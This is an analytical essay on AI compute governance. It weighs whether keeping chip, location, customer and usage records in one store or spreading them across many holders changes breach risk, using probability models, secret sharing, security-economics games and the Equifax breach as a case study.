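# Does spreading compute records across many holders reduce or multiply breach risk?

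## What compute records are and what breach risk means

Compute records show who owns the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, where those chips are, who rents them and how much computing each customer buys. Governments want the records to enforce export controls, which keep the most advanced chips from certain foreign buyers, and to see who could build the most powerful AI models. Rival governments, competitors and criminals would find them useful too. Proposals to collect the records therefore raise the question of whether one agency should keep them all or they should stay spread among the companies that create them. US export rules and a tracking service from the chipmaker Nvidia are already producing such records.

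Spreading compute records across many holders could plausibly either reduce or multiply breach risk, because it affects both how much a break-in exposes and how likely one is. A holder is any body that keeps compute records: an agency, chipmaker, distributor, reseller, cloud provider or data center. An intruder who gets into a single central database gets every record, whereas a break-in at one of many holders exposes only what that holder keeps. But the more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has weak security.

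### Four kinds of record

The sample entries below follow one imaginary server through four sets of files. All the companies, people and figures in them are inventions.

Records of chip ownership and transfer list each sale of a chip or server:

> Server TX-40917, eight AI chips. Sold 3 November 2025 by Tern Street Distribution, Singapore, to Fjordlys Compute, Norway. No resale reported.

The seller is the natural holder of a sales record, but each seller normally has records of only its own sales, so a chipmaker can lose track of a chip after the first resale. A chip registry is meant to fill that gap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a ledger of transfers, perhaps with a unique physical identifier on every chip.

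Location records put the hardware in a building:

> Server TX-40917. Hall 2, rack 118, Fjordlys site near Mo i Rana. Last confirmed 14 December 2025.

The data center's operator routinely has this information. The chipmaker can also hold it through tracking software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Cloud companies often publish little about the location and capacity of their large sites.

A know-your-customer (KYC) file holds the identity, ownership and control information that a provider collects about a customer. Banks have kept such files for decades to stop money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, list what a cloud provider's version might contain, and it is a lot: proof of incorporation, directors, board members, a tax number, and then, for key personnel and every beneficial owner, the person's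 aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. (A beneficial owner is someone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least a quarter of it.) So a file might read:

> Customer 20817 is Saltmarsh Language Labs, in Ireland. Its beneficial owner, M. Deverell, was born in Cork in 1979 and holds 31 percent of the shares. Deverell's passport number and home address are on file. The customer's stated purpose is to train a general language model.

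Last come usage records, which include reports of large training runs. Cloud providers hold these because they bill by the chip-hour:

> From 6 January to 2 April 2026, customer 20817 used 2,048 servers, including TX-40917, for a total of 33.8 million chip-hours and about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The pattern of use is consistent with training.

The last figure is calculated from the one before it. Sastry and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves about 30 percent of that in practice, or roughly 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. Anyone who has the bill can multiply this by the chip-hours listed to estimate the size of the training run, without seeing the customer's code. The result here is nearly twice the 2 × 10²⁵ operations they cite for GPT-4.

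None of the four entries reveals much on its own, but someone who joins them by server and customer number can tell that a particular person's company trained a large model in a particular hall in Norway early in 2026. An intruder who has only the reseller's files can't make that connection.

### What the proposals say about custody

When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify their customers before renting them advanced AI computing, and Chinese companies that could not buy the best US chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim wanted providers to identify every customer above a threshold of computing, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers would keep these records themselves and report to the government only those customers who matched an official "high-risk" profile.

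The scheme's privacy safeguards mainly cover the customer's code and data, which a provider doesn't need to inspect to count chip-hours. The safety of the KYC file depends instead on the provider's own security.

Apart from any effect on breaches, scattering the files also makes the scheme easier to evade, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. A customer can divide a project among several providers and stay below the threshold at each, much as bank customers broke up transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting limit. To catch this, providers have to compare records. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. Pooling the files is the obvious remedy, but it would undo the dispersal.

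Sastry and colleagues proposed a more pooled approach, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger that auditors could check for smuggled chips. They do not say who would hold the ledger, but a single international ledger would most naturally be stored centrally. A separate proposal would have cloud providers and AI developers report large training runs to a regulator.

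They warned that a regulator's collection of usage reports would be a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage", and that even an employee who left the regulator for a competing firm could take damaging knowledge along. Their proposed safeguards are sensible but general: asking for less information, sending it through secure channels and limiting who can see it. They also hope for technology that would let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps from a single bit of information. If it worked, this would be excellent, because the regulator would hold no other details for a thief to steal. They present it as a possibility for future research, not as something a registry could rely on at the time.

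Sastry and colleagues expect better methods of decentralised training, which divides one training run among several data centers, to make large runs harder to identify. Counting large data centers would then be less informative, which may make their registry of individual chips more useful by comparison. The registry would still show who owned the hardware, but it would need usage records to show which chips had worked together.

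The following month, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, treated cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and the state. Their most useful distinction for custody is between keeping a record and reporting it. In many cases, they argue, providers should keep information internally and release it only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. For a very large training run, regulators might require a report even without suspicion. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

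Heim and colleagues say that providers typically keep compute records secure, using encryption and access controls. They also argue that AI companies benefit from sharing a large provider's security, because few customers could afford the same protection alone. In their overall assessment, provider security combined with adequate effort by customers is probably enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced, persistent experts. That assessment covers providers' defences in general, including those around AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about a billing database. Still, compute records would attract well-resourced, persistent attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

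In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) recommend that each country run a confidential central register of advanced AI models. They considered including detailed hardware information but decided against it, arguing that lists of sites could guide sabotage or espionage and that equipment details could help a cyberattacker. They acknowledge that governments store sensitive information about nuclear and chemical plants, but they cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, as a warning about government custody.

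Besides the security risk, McKernon and colleagues expected AI companies to resist reporting chip locations and saw no clear immediate benefit to policymakers. Someone who thinks export enforcement needs those locations could therefore accept the security warning and still want them reported. McKernon and colleagues would still require developers to report the total capacity of their computing clusters and name any cloud provider they use. Their proposal limits what a breach could expose, whoever holds the records.

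### Central store, splitting and copying

These proposals imply three ways of holding records. A central store is one database that holds all or nearly all the records of a kind. Splitting gives each holder a different part of the records, so none has the whole. Copying gives the same record to several holders, so a breach of any one of them exposes it.

Egan and Heim's scheme mostly splits KYC files by customer, since each provider keeps its own, and this limits how many customers one breach exposes. Records can also be split by content, as when a reseller holds the record of the sale and the cloud company holds the record of the tenant. That limits how much an intruder learns about any one customer.

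"Centralising" records with a regulator usually means copying them, although people often talk as though the data would move. A cloud provider that reports a training run still needs its billing records, and a distributor still needs its sales ledger, so the reported information ends up in at least two places. Because records can be copied, "many holders" is also ambiguous. It could describe ten companies that each hold a tenth of the records or ten that each hold all of them, and those situations are very different.

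### Four measures of breach risk

A breach here means the unauthorized disclosure of records, whether through hacking, a stolen password or an insider. Tampering and outages are separate problems, which extra copies can reduce even though they don't help keep records secret. Copies help an auditor notice that someone has altered a ledger, and they keep the data available when one system fails.

Even with that restriction, "breach risk" can mean at least four things:

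- the chance of any breach, at any holder;
- the expected number of records exposed, which is the average over many imagined years, counting each record once;
- the chance that everything is exposed;
- the chance that one given record is exposed.

Suppose there are 1,000 records, each holder has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, breaches are independent, and an intruder takes everything the holder has. The table compares a central store with no surviving originals, an even split among ten companies, the same split plus a full copy at an agency, and full copies at all ten companies.

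| Measure, over one year | Central store | Split among ten | Split among ten, plus agency copy | Full copies at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any breach | 5% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
| Expected records exposed | 50 | 50 | 98 | 401 |
| Chance that everything is exposed | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that one given record is exposed | 5% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

In this example, splitting the records replaces a rare total loss with more frequent small ones. The eightfold rise in risk in the top row makes splitting look reckless, while the third row makes it look nearly perfect. Both figures are correct, but splitting doesn't change the average customer's own risk. Adding the agency copy brings back the possibility of total loss and nearly doubles the risk to each record.

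The 1 in 10 trillion figure is not credible because it holds only if the ten breaches are independent, and companies that use the same software or supplier can be breached by the same attack.

Assuming that all ten companies are equally secure is also an unrealistic simplification. Suppose that nine of them have a 1 percent chance of a breach and the tenth has a 41 percent chance. The expected number of records exposed is still 50, but a customer of the tenth company is 41 times as likely to have its record exposed as a customer of any other. A regulator could find the average acceptable even though the tenth company's customers face a very high risk.

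For compute records, the expected number of records exposed is probably the least informative of the four measures. It suits consumer data, where a million stolen card numbers are roughly a million times as bad as one. Egan and Heim thought their initial threshold would catch only a handful of models, so a theft of KYC files could expose very few records and still identify most of the companies at the frontier. The chance that everything is exposed matters most to a government worried about a rival seeing compute use across the whole country. An AI company will care more about its own record, so it needs to know how many holders have a copy and how secure the weakest one is.

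## A model of splitting, copying and shared weaknesses

Whether splitting makes compute records safer depends mostly on how much weaker security is at the small holders than at a central store, and on how much worse it is to lose the whole register at once than in pieces. The model below relates these two factors using basic probability. Apart from two figures on chip ownership, its inputs are illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of real breach rates.

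### Fifty holders against one

Suppose n holders each have a probability p of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, so one holder's breach makes another's no more likely. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a central store has a 2 percent chance of a breach, dividing its records equally among 50 companies that are each just as secure raises the chance of at least one breach to about 64 percent. As in the earlier ten-company example, the split leaves the expected loss unchanged, here at 2 percent of the register.

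Fifty companies probably won't all be as secure as one well-funded agency, though. If each has a 6 percent chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is about 95 percent, and the expected loss is 6 percent of the register, three times the central store's. This expected loss doesn't depend on the number of companies, so it would be the same with 5,000.

When m holders each have a copy of a given record, the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, gives the chance that this record leaks. With five holders, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach, that is about 9.6 percent, nearly five times the risk with one.

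If the five holders have unequal risks, the least secure one matters most. If four each have a 1 percent chance of a breach and the fifth has a 20 percent chance, the record has a 23 percent chance of leaking. Eliminating the risk at the four safer holders would lower this only to 20 percent, while cutting the fifth's risk to 1 percent would lower it to about 5 percent.

### When the whole is worth more than its parts

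In the model so far, a stolen record does the same harm whatever other records the thief has. To drop that assumption, let the harm from losing a share s of the register be sᵃ, where losing the whole register counts as 1. The exponent a describes how harm grows with the size of the theft.

Call the central store's breach probability P. Its expected harm is P × 1, or simply P. After an equal split, each of the n holders has a probability p of losing a share 1/n, so the expected harm is

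n × p × (1/n)ᵃ = p × n¹⁻ᵃ

Splitting does less harm than the central store when this is smaller than P, which rearranges to

p < nᵃ⁻¹ × P

Splitting breaks even when each small holder's breach probability is nᵃ⁻¹ times the central store's. With a = 1, this factor is 1, so splitting helps only if the small holders are more secure than the central store. With a = 1.5 and 50 holders, the factor is the square root of 50, about 7.1. If the central store's breach probability is 2 percent, splitting then helps as long as each small holder's is below about 14 percent.

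| Arrangement | Chance of any breach | Expected share of records lost | Expected harm at a = 1.5, as a share of the harm from total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store at 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 holders at 2% | 64% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50 holders at 6% | 95% | 6% | 0.8% |

The arrangement in the bottom row is the worst of the three on two measures, but on the last measure it causes less than half as much harm as the central store.

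One way to choose a value of a for compute records is to estimate how much worse a breach would be if the thief got twice as much. If it would be twice as bad, a is 1. If it would be about 2.8 times as bad, a is 1.5, and if it would be four times as bad, a is 2.

There are decent reasons to think a is above 1 for a rival government. It can learn more from sales and customer records by joining them than by reading them separately, as with the imaginary server in Norway. Its estimate of a country's total computing power also gets much better as the gaps in the records close, because any large gap could hide a large cluster.

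Other thieves need much less. A saboteur may want only one building's address, and a smuggler may want only the name of one distributor with stock to sell. For them a is below 1, since most of the damage comes from losing the first few records. At a = 0.5, each of the 50 holders would need a breach probability below about 0.3 percent to match the central store, so splitting would almost certainly make things worse. The same applies to political damage if the first leak, whatever its size, turns companies against reporting.

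The right value of *a* therefore depends on the thief, and an agency has to decide which thief worries it most.

The break-even condition also assumes that thieves don't pool what they take or sell it to the same buyer, because it adds up the harm of each breach separately. If everything stolen in a year reaches one intelligence service, the expected harm with 50 holders, each with a 6 percent breach probability, and a = 1.5 roughly doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 percent of the harm from total loss. That is still a bit below the central store's 2 percent, but the break-even probability falls from 14 percent to about 7 percent.

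Waiting also helps the buyer. At 6 percent a year, about 27 percent of the holders would have at least one breach over five years. Four-year-old billing data may not be worth much, but a data center doesn't move, so a patient buyer could assemble a fair part of the location records.

### Unequal shares

Holders in the chip business do not have equal shares. If one company holds half of a register and 49 others divide the rest, the register is much closer to a central store than an equal split among 50 holders would be.

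The effective number of holders corrects for unequal shares. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For fifty equal holders, it is 1 ÷ (50 × 0.02²), or 50. In the lopsided case, it is about 3.9. At a = 2, the effective number replaces n in the break-even condition, provided all holders have the same breach probability. At other values of a, it is only a guide, and the exact calculation uses the sum of the shares, each raised to the power a.

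Real ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its data set misses some owners, so the share is approximate. Google alone holds around 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

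If every owner kept the records of its own chips, and shares were measured by computing power, the effective number of holders could not be much above 9. This is true even if the other four companies divided their 46 percent equally and thousands of tiny owners shared the remaining 29 percent. Adding more small owners would hardly change the number.

The unequal shares may have some security benefit, because the largest companies may also be the best defended. If each holder has its own breach probability pᵢ and share sᵢ, splitting does less expected harm than a central store when the sum of pᵢ × sᵢᵃ over all holders is below P. If the big five each have a 2 percent chance of a breach, and 45 small companies with a 20 percent chance each divide the other 29 percent of the register, the expected share lost is high, at 7.2 percent. But at a = 1.5 the expected harm is about 1 percent of the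 harm from total loss, half the central store's figure, because each small company holds so little of the register.

### A weakness that every holder shares

All of these figures still depend on the breaches being independent, which they won't be if one attack can reach many holders. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) studies this kind of theft, in which a thief finds one vulnerability in a packaged system and uses it against many of the organizations that have installed it.

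To include it, let q be the yearly probability that a shared weakness exposes every holder at once. In the remaining years the holders face their separate risks as before. The expected harm after splitting becomes

q + (1 − q) × p × n¹⁻ᵃ

The first term does not depend on n. With 50 holders, a = 1.5 and a central store at 2 percent, a shared weakness with q = 1 percent lowers the break-even probability for the small holders from 14 percent to about 7 percent. If q reaches 2 percent, splitting cannot be better than the central store, however careful the individual holders are, because the shared weakness alone causes as much expected harm as the central store would.

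The chance of total loss changes far more. With 50 independent holders, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach, it is 0.02⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁵. It rises to 1 percent when q is 1 percent.

Even so, technical work on dividing data often assumes that breaches are independent. Xing and Levitin (2017), in *Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system*, model an attacker whose virtual machine lands on the same physical server as the victim's and reads its data. They treat the attacker's successes on different servers as independent events. That may be reasonable for random placement on servers, but it would poorly describe 50 companies that share one software supplier.

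Two considerations reduce the added risk from shared weaknesses. First, a central store may run the same flawed software. P then already includes that danger, so the comparison should count only the extra exposure that splitting creates. Second, a shared weakness seldom reaches every holder. At a = 1.5, a weakness that exposes 30 percent of the register does about 16 percent of the harm of exposing all of it.

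Suppose five holders of the same record each have a 2 percent chance of a breach, but they all depend on one platform and can only fail together. The record's chance of leaking is then 2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if the breaches were independent. Given the same individual risks, a common platform removes the benefit of splitting records but reduces the added risk of copying them. A regulator that insists on copies might therefore prefer their holders to share one excellent system, although every copy would then depend on that system's security.

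### Attackers who prefer large stores

The values of p and P are so far unexplained. A breach requires an attempt and a failed defence, and the number of attempts depends on what there is to steal.

If a central store attracts 20 serious attempts a year and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, its yearly breach probability is about 2 percent. If a small holder attracts two attempts a year, each with a 3 percent chance of success, its yearly probability is about 6 percent. Each attempt is 30 times less likely to succeed against the central store, but the store's yearly risk is only three times lower. Comparing security budgets or audit scores would therefore overstate the central store's advantage.

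How much weight to put on this depends on the attacker. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* describes financially motivated criminals, whose gains are finite and who must expect a profit after costs. They need attacks that scale cheaply or an efficient way to find worthwhile victims in a large population. A small reseller's ledger may not repay a custom attack, so obscurity gives it some protection. It loses that protection if attacks get cheaper, or if it shares a weakness with hundreds of other resellers and the same attack works on all of them for little extra cost.

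Foreign intelligence services don't need to profit from each break-in. Herley accepts that the traditional approach of defending against every attack suits high-assurance settings, and holding compute records that a rival state wants may well be one.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a determined attacker by giving the attacker and the defender each a cost of effort and a value for success. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A reseller could easily be in the second situation, because its old sales records may be worth almost nothing to its own business and a great deal to a foreign government.

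### Secret sharing

Ordinary splitting gives a thief something for every break-in. Threshold secret sharing gives the thief nothing until several holders have fallen.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. The standard example, for k = 2, uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden as the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. One holder gets the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For k = 3 a parabola replaces the line, and larger values of k use polynomials of higher degree. The real scheme works with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every possible secret equally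 likely to a thief with too few pieces.

Before this, the obvious solutions were impractical. Shamir cites a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

If each of n independent holders has a breach probability p, the chance that at least k of them fall in the same year is

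the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from n. With five holders at 2 percent and a threshold of three, this comes to about 0.008 percent, or 1 in 13,000. If the holders are three times as weak, at 6 percent, it is about 0.2 percent, still a tenth of the central store's risk. But add a shared weakness with q = 1 percent and the answer is 1 percent in both cases, give or take a fifth of a percentage point. The mathematics of the pieces can't help if one stolen credential opens all five safes.

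In practice, one would encrypt the register and split only the key among the holders, which is the use Shamir had in mind. He says that keeping a key in one guarded place is the most secure choice, but an accident there could make it permanently unavailable, and storing copies elsewhere "increases the danger of security breaches". With a three-of-five scheme, the holders can recover the key after any two pieces are destroyed, and a thief who copies two of the others can't reconstruct it. The holders can also replace all the pieces without changing the key. Old pieces don't combine with new ones, so regular replacement protects against a thief who collects one piece a year.

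The method suits what he calls "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which fairly describes competing cloud companies and the agencies that regulate them. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can open the register or block the others from opening it.

The key must still exist somewhere, at least briefly, whenever someone uses the registry. An export officer looking up a shipment, for example, needs readable records. In Shamir's example, a machine that signs a company's cheques assembles the key from three executives' cards, signs, and then destroys the key. A registry could answer queries in a similar way, but an intruder inside the machine while the key was assembled would not have to steal any pieces. Secret sharing also does not protect the companies' original billing and sales records, so it is most useful for the extra copy that a government would otherwise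 keep.

### One record or the whole register

Economists had terms for these differences before people working on computer security needed them. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, such as a flood defence, and economists usually assumed that its amount equals the sum of what people contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. The smallest contribution sets the level for everyone under the weakest-link rule, and the largest does under the best-shot rule.

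Varian applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems and used city walls to explain them. A city's defence may depend on the total work of the builders, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

An attacker who wants a record that several companies hold only needs to break into the one that is cheapest to breach. Suppose breaking into five companies would cost $900,000, $700,000, $400,000, $300,000 and $20,000. If all five have the record, stealing it costs $20,000. If they have split the register among them and the attacker wants all of it, the attacker must breach all five, which costs $2.32 million. If the weakest company then spends enough on security to raise the cost of breaching it to $200,000, the copied record becomes ten times as expensive to steal, while the cost of stealing the whole split register rises by only 8 percent.

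In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) give an example very close to a split register, in which the plan for a new technology is spread across a company's network and is considerably more valuable to an attacker when complete. They class this as a total-effort problem, in which security depends on the average protection across machines, because the attacker has to compromise them one by one.

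A thief who needs every record in the register can be stopped by the single best-defended holder, so the best-shot rule applies. But most thieves would settle for most of the records. Based on Epoch AI's ownership figures, five successful break-ins at the right companies could expose the owners' records for 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

The same copies can make information easier to keep available but harder to keep secret. Grossklags and colleagues note that censored information stays available as long as one computer that has it survives, which makes availability a best-shot problem. But information stays secret only as long as every computer that has it is safe.

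### What each holder has reason to spend

So far, we have treated each holder's security as fixed. But companies choose how much to spend on it, and their choices depend on what others do.

Varian finds that under the total-effort rule, the company with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the company with the least to gain per dollar determines how safe everyone is, and the others gain nothing by doing more than it does. The weakest-link rule fits copied records well, which is discouraging because the security of an AI company's record then depends on whichever reseller or landlord cares least.

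He also finds that as the number of participants grows, systems become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest link. Adding participants weakens a weakest-link system only if they differ, because a larger group is then more likely to include a very bad one. If one company in ten is careless, a random group of five includes a careless one 41 percent of the time, and a random group of 50 almost always does. A strict minimum standard for anyone who receives a copy could therefore be more useful than keeping the list of recipients short, though a regulator could do both.

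Varian's result on liability is consistent with this. In the weakest-link case, making companies pay for any failure, regardless of fault, is not generally enough. A court has to set a standard of due care and hold liable the companies that fall below it.

Experiments give some support to the underlying theory of public goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, in experiments where people moved in turn. People seem to contribute more when they can see that their own failure would make the whole group fail. This may not apply to a reseller that never learns where a leaked record came from, because it can't see whether its own failure caused the leak.

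*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) is about companies whose failures spread to one another. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still load a bomb from a connecting flight, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

Their numerical example has two companies. Each faces a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 through its own failure and a 10 percent chance of suffering that loss through the other's, unless the other has protected itself. Protection costs 185 and prevents only a company's own failures. It saves an expected 200 if the other company is protected, so it is worth buying. It saves only 180 if the other is unprotected, because the other's failure would sometimes have caused the loss anyway. So either both protect themselves or neither does. If neither does, each expects to lose 280, much more than the 185 each would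 pay if both were protected, but neither has a reason to protect itself first.

Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect, because a bomb can destroy only one plane, whereas a virus on one machine can reach all the others. With the same numbers, protection is worth about 77 to a company on a network with nine unprotected partners, and about 1 to a company with 49. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected partners grows.

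A key assumption is that a second failure does no further damage. This is a natural assumption for a secret, so copied records have the same problem even when their holders share no network. Once one company has leaked a customer's file, the others' care no longer keeps it secret. If anything, the example understates the problem for compute records, because each company in it bears its own losses, whereas much of the harm falls on the tenant when a cloud provider leaks a tenant's file.

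Kunreuther and Heal consider fines, subsidies, insurance and regulation as remedies. They also suggest that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse luggage from airlines that don't. A chipmaker could similarly refuse to supply distributors with poor security. In a follow-up, *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) allow for unequal companies and work out when a change by some participants is enough to make the rest follow. A chipmaker or a very large cloud company would be the natural one to start such a change.

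### The weakest target

Grossklags and colleagues add a "weakest target" game to the older theory, in which the attacker compromises whichever participant has the lowest protection and leaves the others unharmed. This game fits an attacker who doesn't much care which victim they get, such as a criminal looking for machines to send spam.

Each participant then wants to be slightly safer than the least safe one. If everybody spends the same small amount, anyone can avoid the attack by spending a little more, and the others have to respond. When the attacker always succeeds against the weakest participant, no set of fixed choices is stable, so participants have to randomise. In almost all settings they spend more in total than a planner would want, much of it to push the attack onto somebody else.

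In the planner's solution, one participant spends nothing on protection and is attacked, while everyone else spends just enough to be a less attractive target. Better still, the victim can be a honeypot, a decoy system built for attackers to break into. If the attacker is weak enough for good protection to defeat the attack, full protection by everyone becomes stable, provided it costs no more than insuring against the loss.

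For a split register, this weakest-target game is a passable description of an opportunist who will take any company's customer list, and decoy ledgers full of invented shipments might be a cheap defence. The game is misleading for copied records. If five companies hold the same customer's file and the attacker breaches one, the other four are unharmed, but the customer has still lost its secret. The customer therefore faces a weakest-link problem, even though the companies face a weakest-target one.

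The term "insurance" also has to be adapted to compute records. Grossklags and colleagues use it for measures that reduce the size of a loss, such as backups, but a backup can't make a leaked record secret again. The nearest equivalent is to keep less data, by deleting old files or by never collecting hardware details, as McKernon and colleagues recommended for model registries.

The outcome of the game is worse when the participants are unequal. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) finds that if at least one member of a group has little of value to lose, incentives become perverse and defence very ineffective. That member has no reason to avoid being the weakest, so it remains the easiest target, and the others have little reason to protect themselves more than slightly better than it does. A small reseller with copies of its larger customers' records could easily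 be that member.

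## Equifax and the US personnel office: one large store in private and public hands

In the model, the central store is just a number of records and a chance of losing them. Equifax, a US credit bureau, was close to a real example. In 2017, thieves stole personal details of nearly half the US population from it. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on federal employees, discovered that its background checks on people seeking security clearances had been stolen.

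The breach at Equifax, a private company, is evidence against the common belief that leaving records with companies avoids creating a single large target. The breach at the US personnel office is evidence against another common belief, that keeping records in one official store avoids the risk that one holder has poor security.

### Seventy-six days inside Equifax

Credit bureaus such as Equifax compile records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. Equifax also ran an online portal where people could upload documents to dispute mistakes in their credit reports. The portal used Apache Struts, a common free framework for building web applications.

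On 8 March 2017, a federal team that warns of software flaws publicised one in Struts that let an outsider run commands on the affected machine. *Data Protection* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs what happened next. It relies on Equifax's documents, interviews with Equifax staff and forensic work by the company's consultant, so it is largely the company's own account of its failure.

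Within two days of the warning, unidentified people had scanned Equifax's systems, found the portal and confirmed that they could run commands on it, but they took nothing. Equifax had circulated the warning to its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have patched the portal never received it. About a week after the warning, the company scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal.

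On 13 May, attackers, who may or may not have been the same people, got in through the portal, which was connected to three databases. They found a data store containing personal information and unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into another 48 databases unrelated to disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and sent the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections that looked like ordinary web traffic.

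Equifax had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of an attack, but it needed a valid digital certificate, and the certificate had expired. GAO dates the expiry to about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee, in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), says that Equifax failed to renew the certificate for 19 months. By either account, the device had been letting encrypted traffic through uninspected since long before the attackers arrived.

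An administrator found the problem during a routine check on 29 July, replaced the certificate, and saw signs of the intrusion once inspection resumed. Equifax blocked several internet addresses, but suspicious traffic continued from another, which belonged to a German internet provider and was leased to a Chinese one, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018). Equifax then took the portal offline, ending the attack after about 76 days. The flaw had gone unpatched for 145 days, by the committee's count as quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*.

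It took Equifax much longer to work out whose data it had lost. It first announced 143 million people, then found that a query it thought had returned nothing had exposed another 2.5 million. In March 2018 it identified 2.4 million more, whose names and partial driver's licence details were in a table it had overlooked. Some of this last group had already been counted, so the US total is between 145.5 and 147.9 million. Almost all of them had their Social Security numbers exposed, which Americans use to identify themselves for tax, benefits and credit, and about 99 million had their addresses exposed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Congress finds Equifax failed to take basic security measures* (2018).

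The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Equifax Data Breach* reports that Equifax agreed in July 2019 to pay up to $700 million. That is less than $5 for each person affected. In February 2020, the US Justice Department announced charges against four members of the Chinese military for the theft. The charges are only accusations, but if they are true, a foreign state stole the data, and compute records would attract the same kind of attacker.

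### What neglect explains and what size explains

The House committee called the breach "entirely preventable", and most of the listed failures support that. A stale mailing list, an expired certificate and passwords stored in plain text are ordinary neglect, as is the lack of any limit on how often someone could query a database, which GAO also mentions. The expired certificate wasn't unusual, since the committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

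A small distributor could make every mistake Equifax made, and its customers would be just as exposed. Concentration made the consequences worse, because the same lapses at a regional lender would have exposed only that lender's borrowers, whereas at Equifax they exposed about 147 million people.

Size probably also made the lapses more likely. The committee blamed Equifax's aggressive growth and accumulation of data for its complicated collection of old, custom-built systems, which were hard to secure. A company with one web server doesn't need a network scan to know what software it runs. A store that grows by absorbing other systems gains more places where a flaw can go unnoticed.

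Equifax had not segmented its network, so someone who broke into one part could move to another. Its data sat in many databases, but anyone who found the stored passwords could get into them almost as easily as into a single database. The attackers reached 51 of them. A measure of how dispersed records are should therefore count the separate break-ins needed to collect them, because the number of databases or offices can be a poor guide.

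Still, the attackers apparently did not get the main credit histories. They took identity details, about 209,000 credit card numbers, and dispute documents concerning about 182,000 people. To work out who was affected, Equifax compared the stolen fragments with its core credit-reporting databases, which the attackers apparently had not reached. Some data was still separated by content, which limited what the attackers learned about each person, though not how many people they learned about. The model's assumption that an intruder takes everything a holder has is too pessimistic here.

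The Equifax breach may understate the risk to compute records, because there are so few of them. Stealing data on 147 million people took weeks and thousands of queries, which gave Equifax many chances to notice if it had been looking. A list of every large customer for AI computing might have only a few thousand rows and fit in an email attachment. A thief could copy it with one query, which no sensible limit on the number or size of queries would block. Defences that rely on spotting large transfers of data would do little to protect it.

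### Three bureaus, three copies

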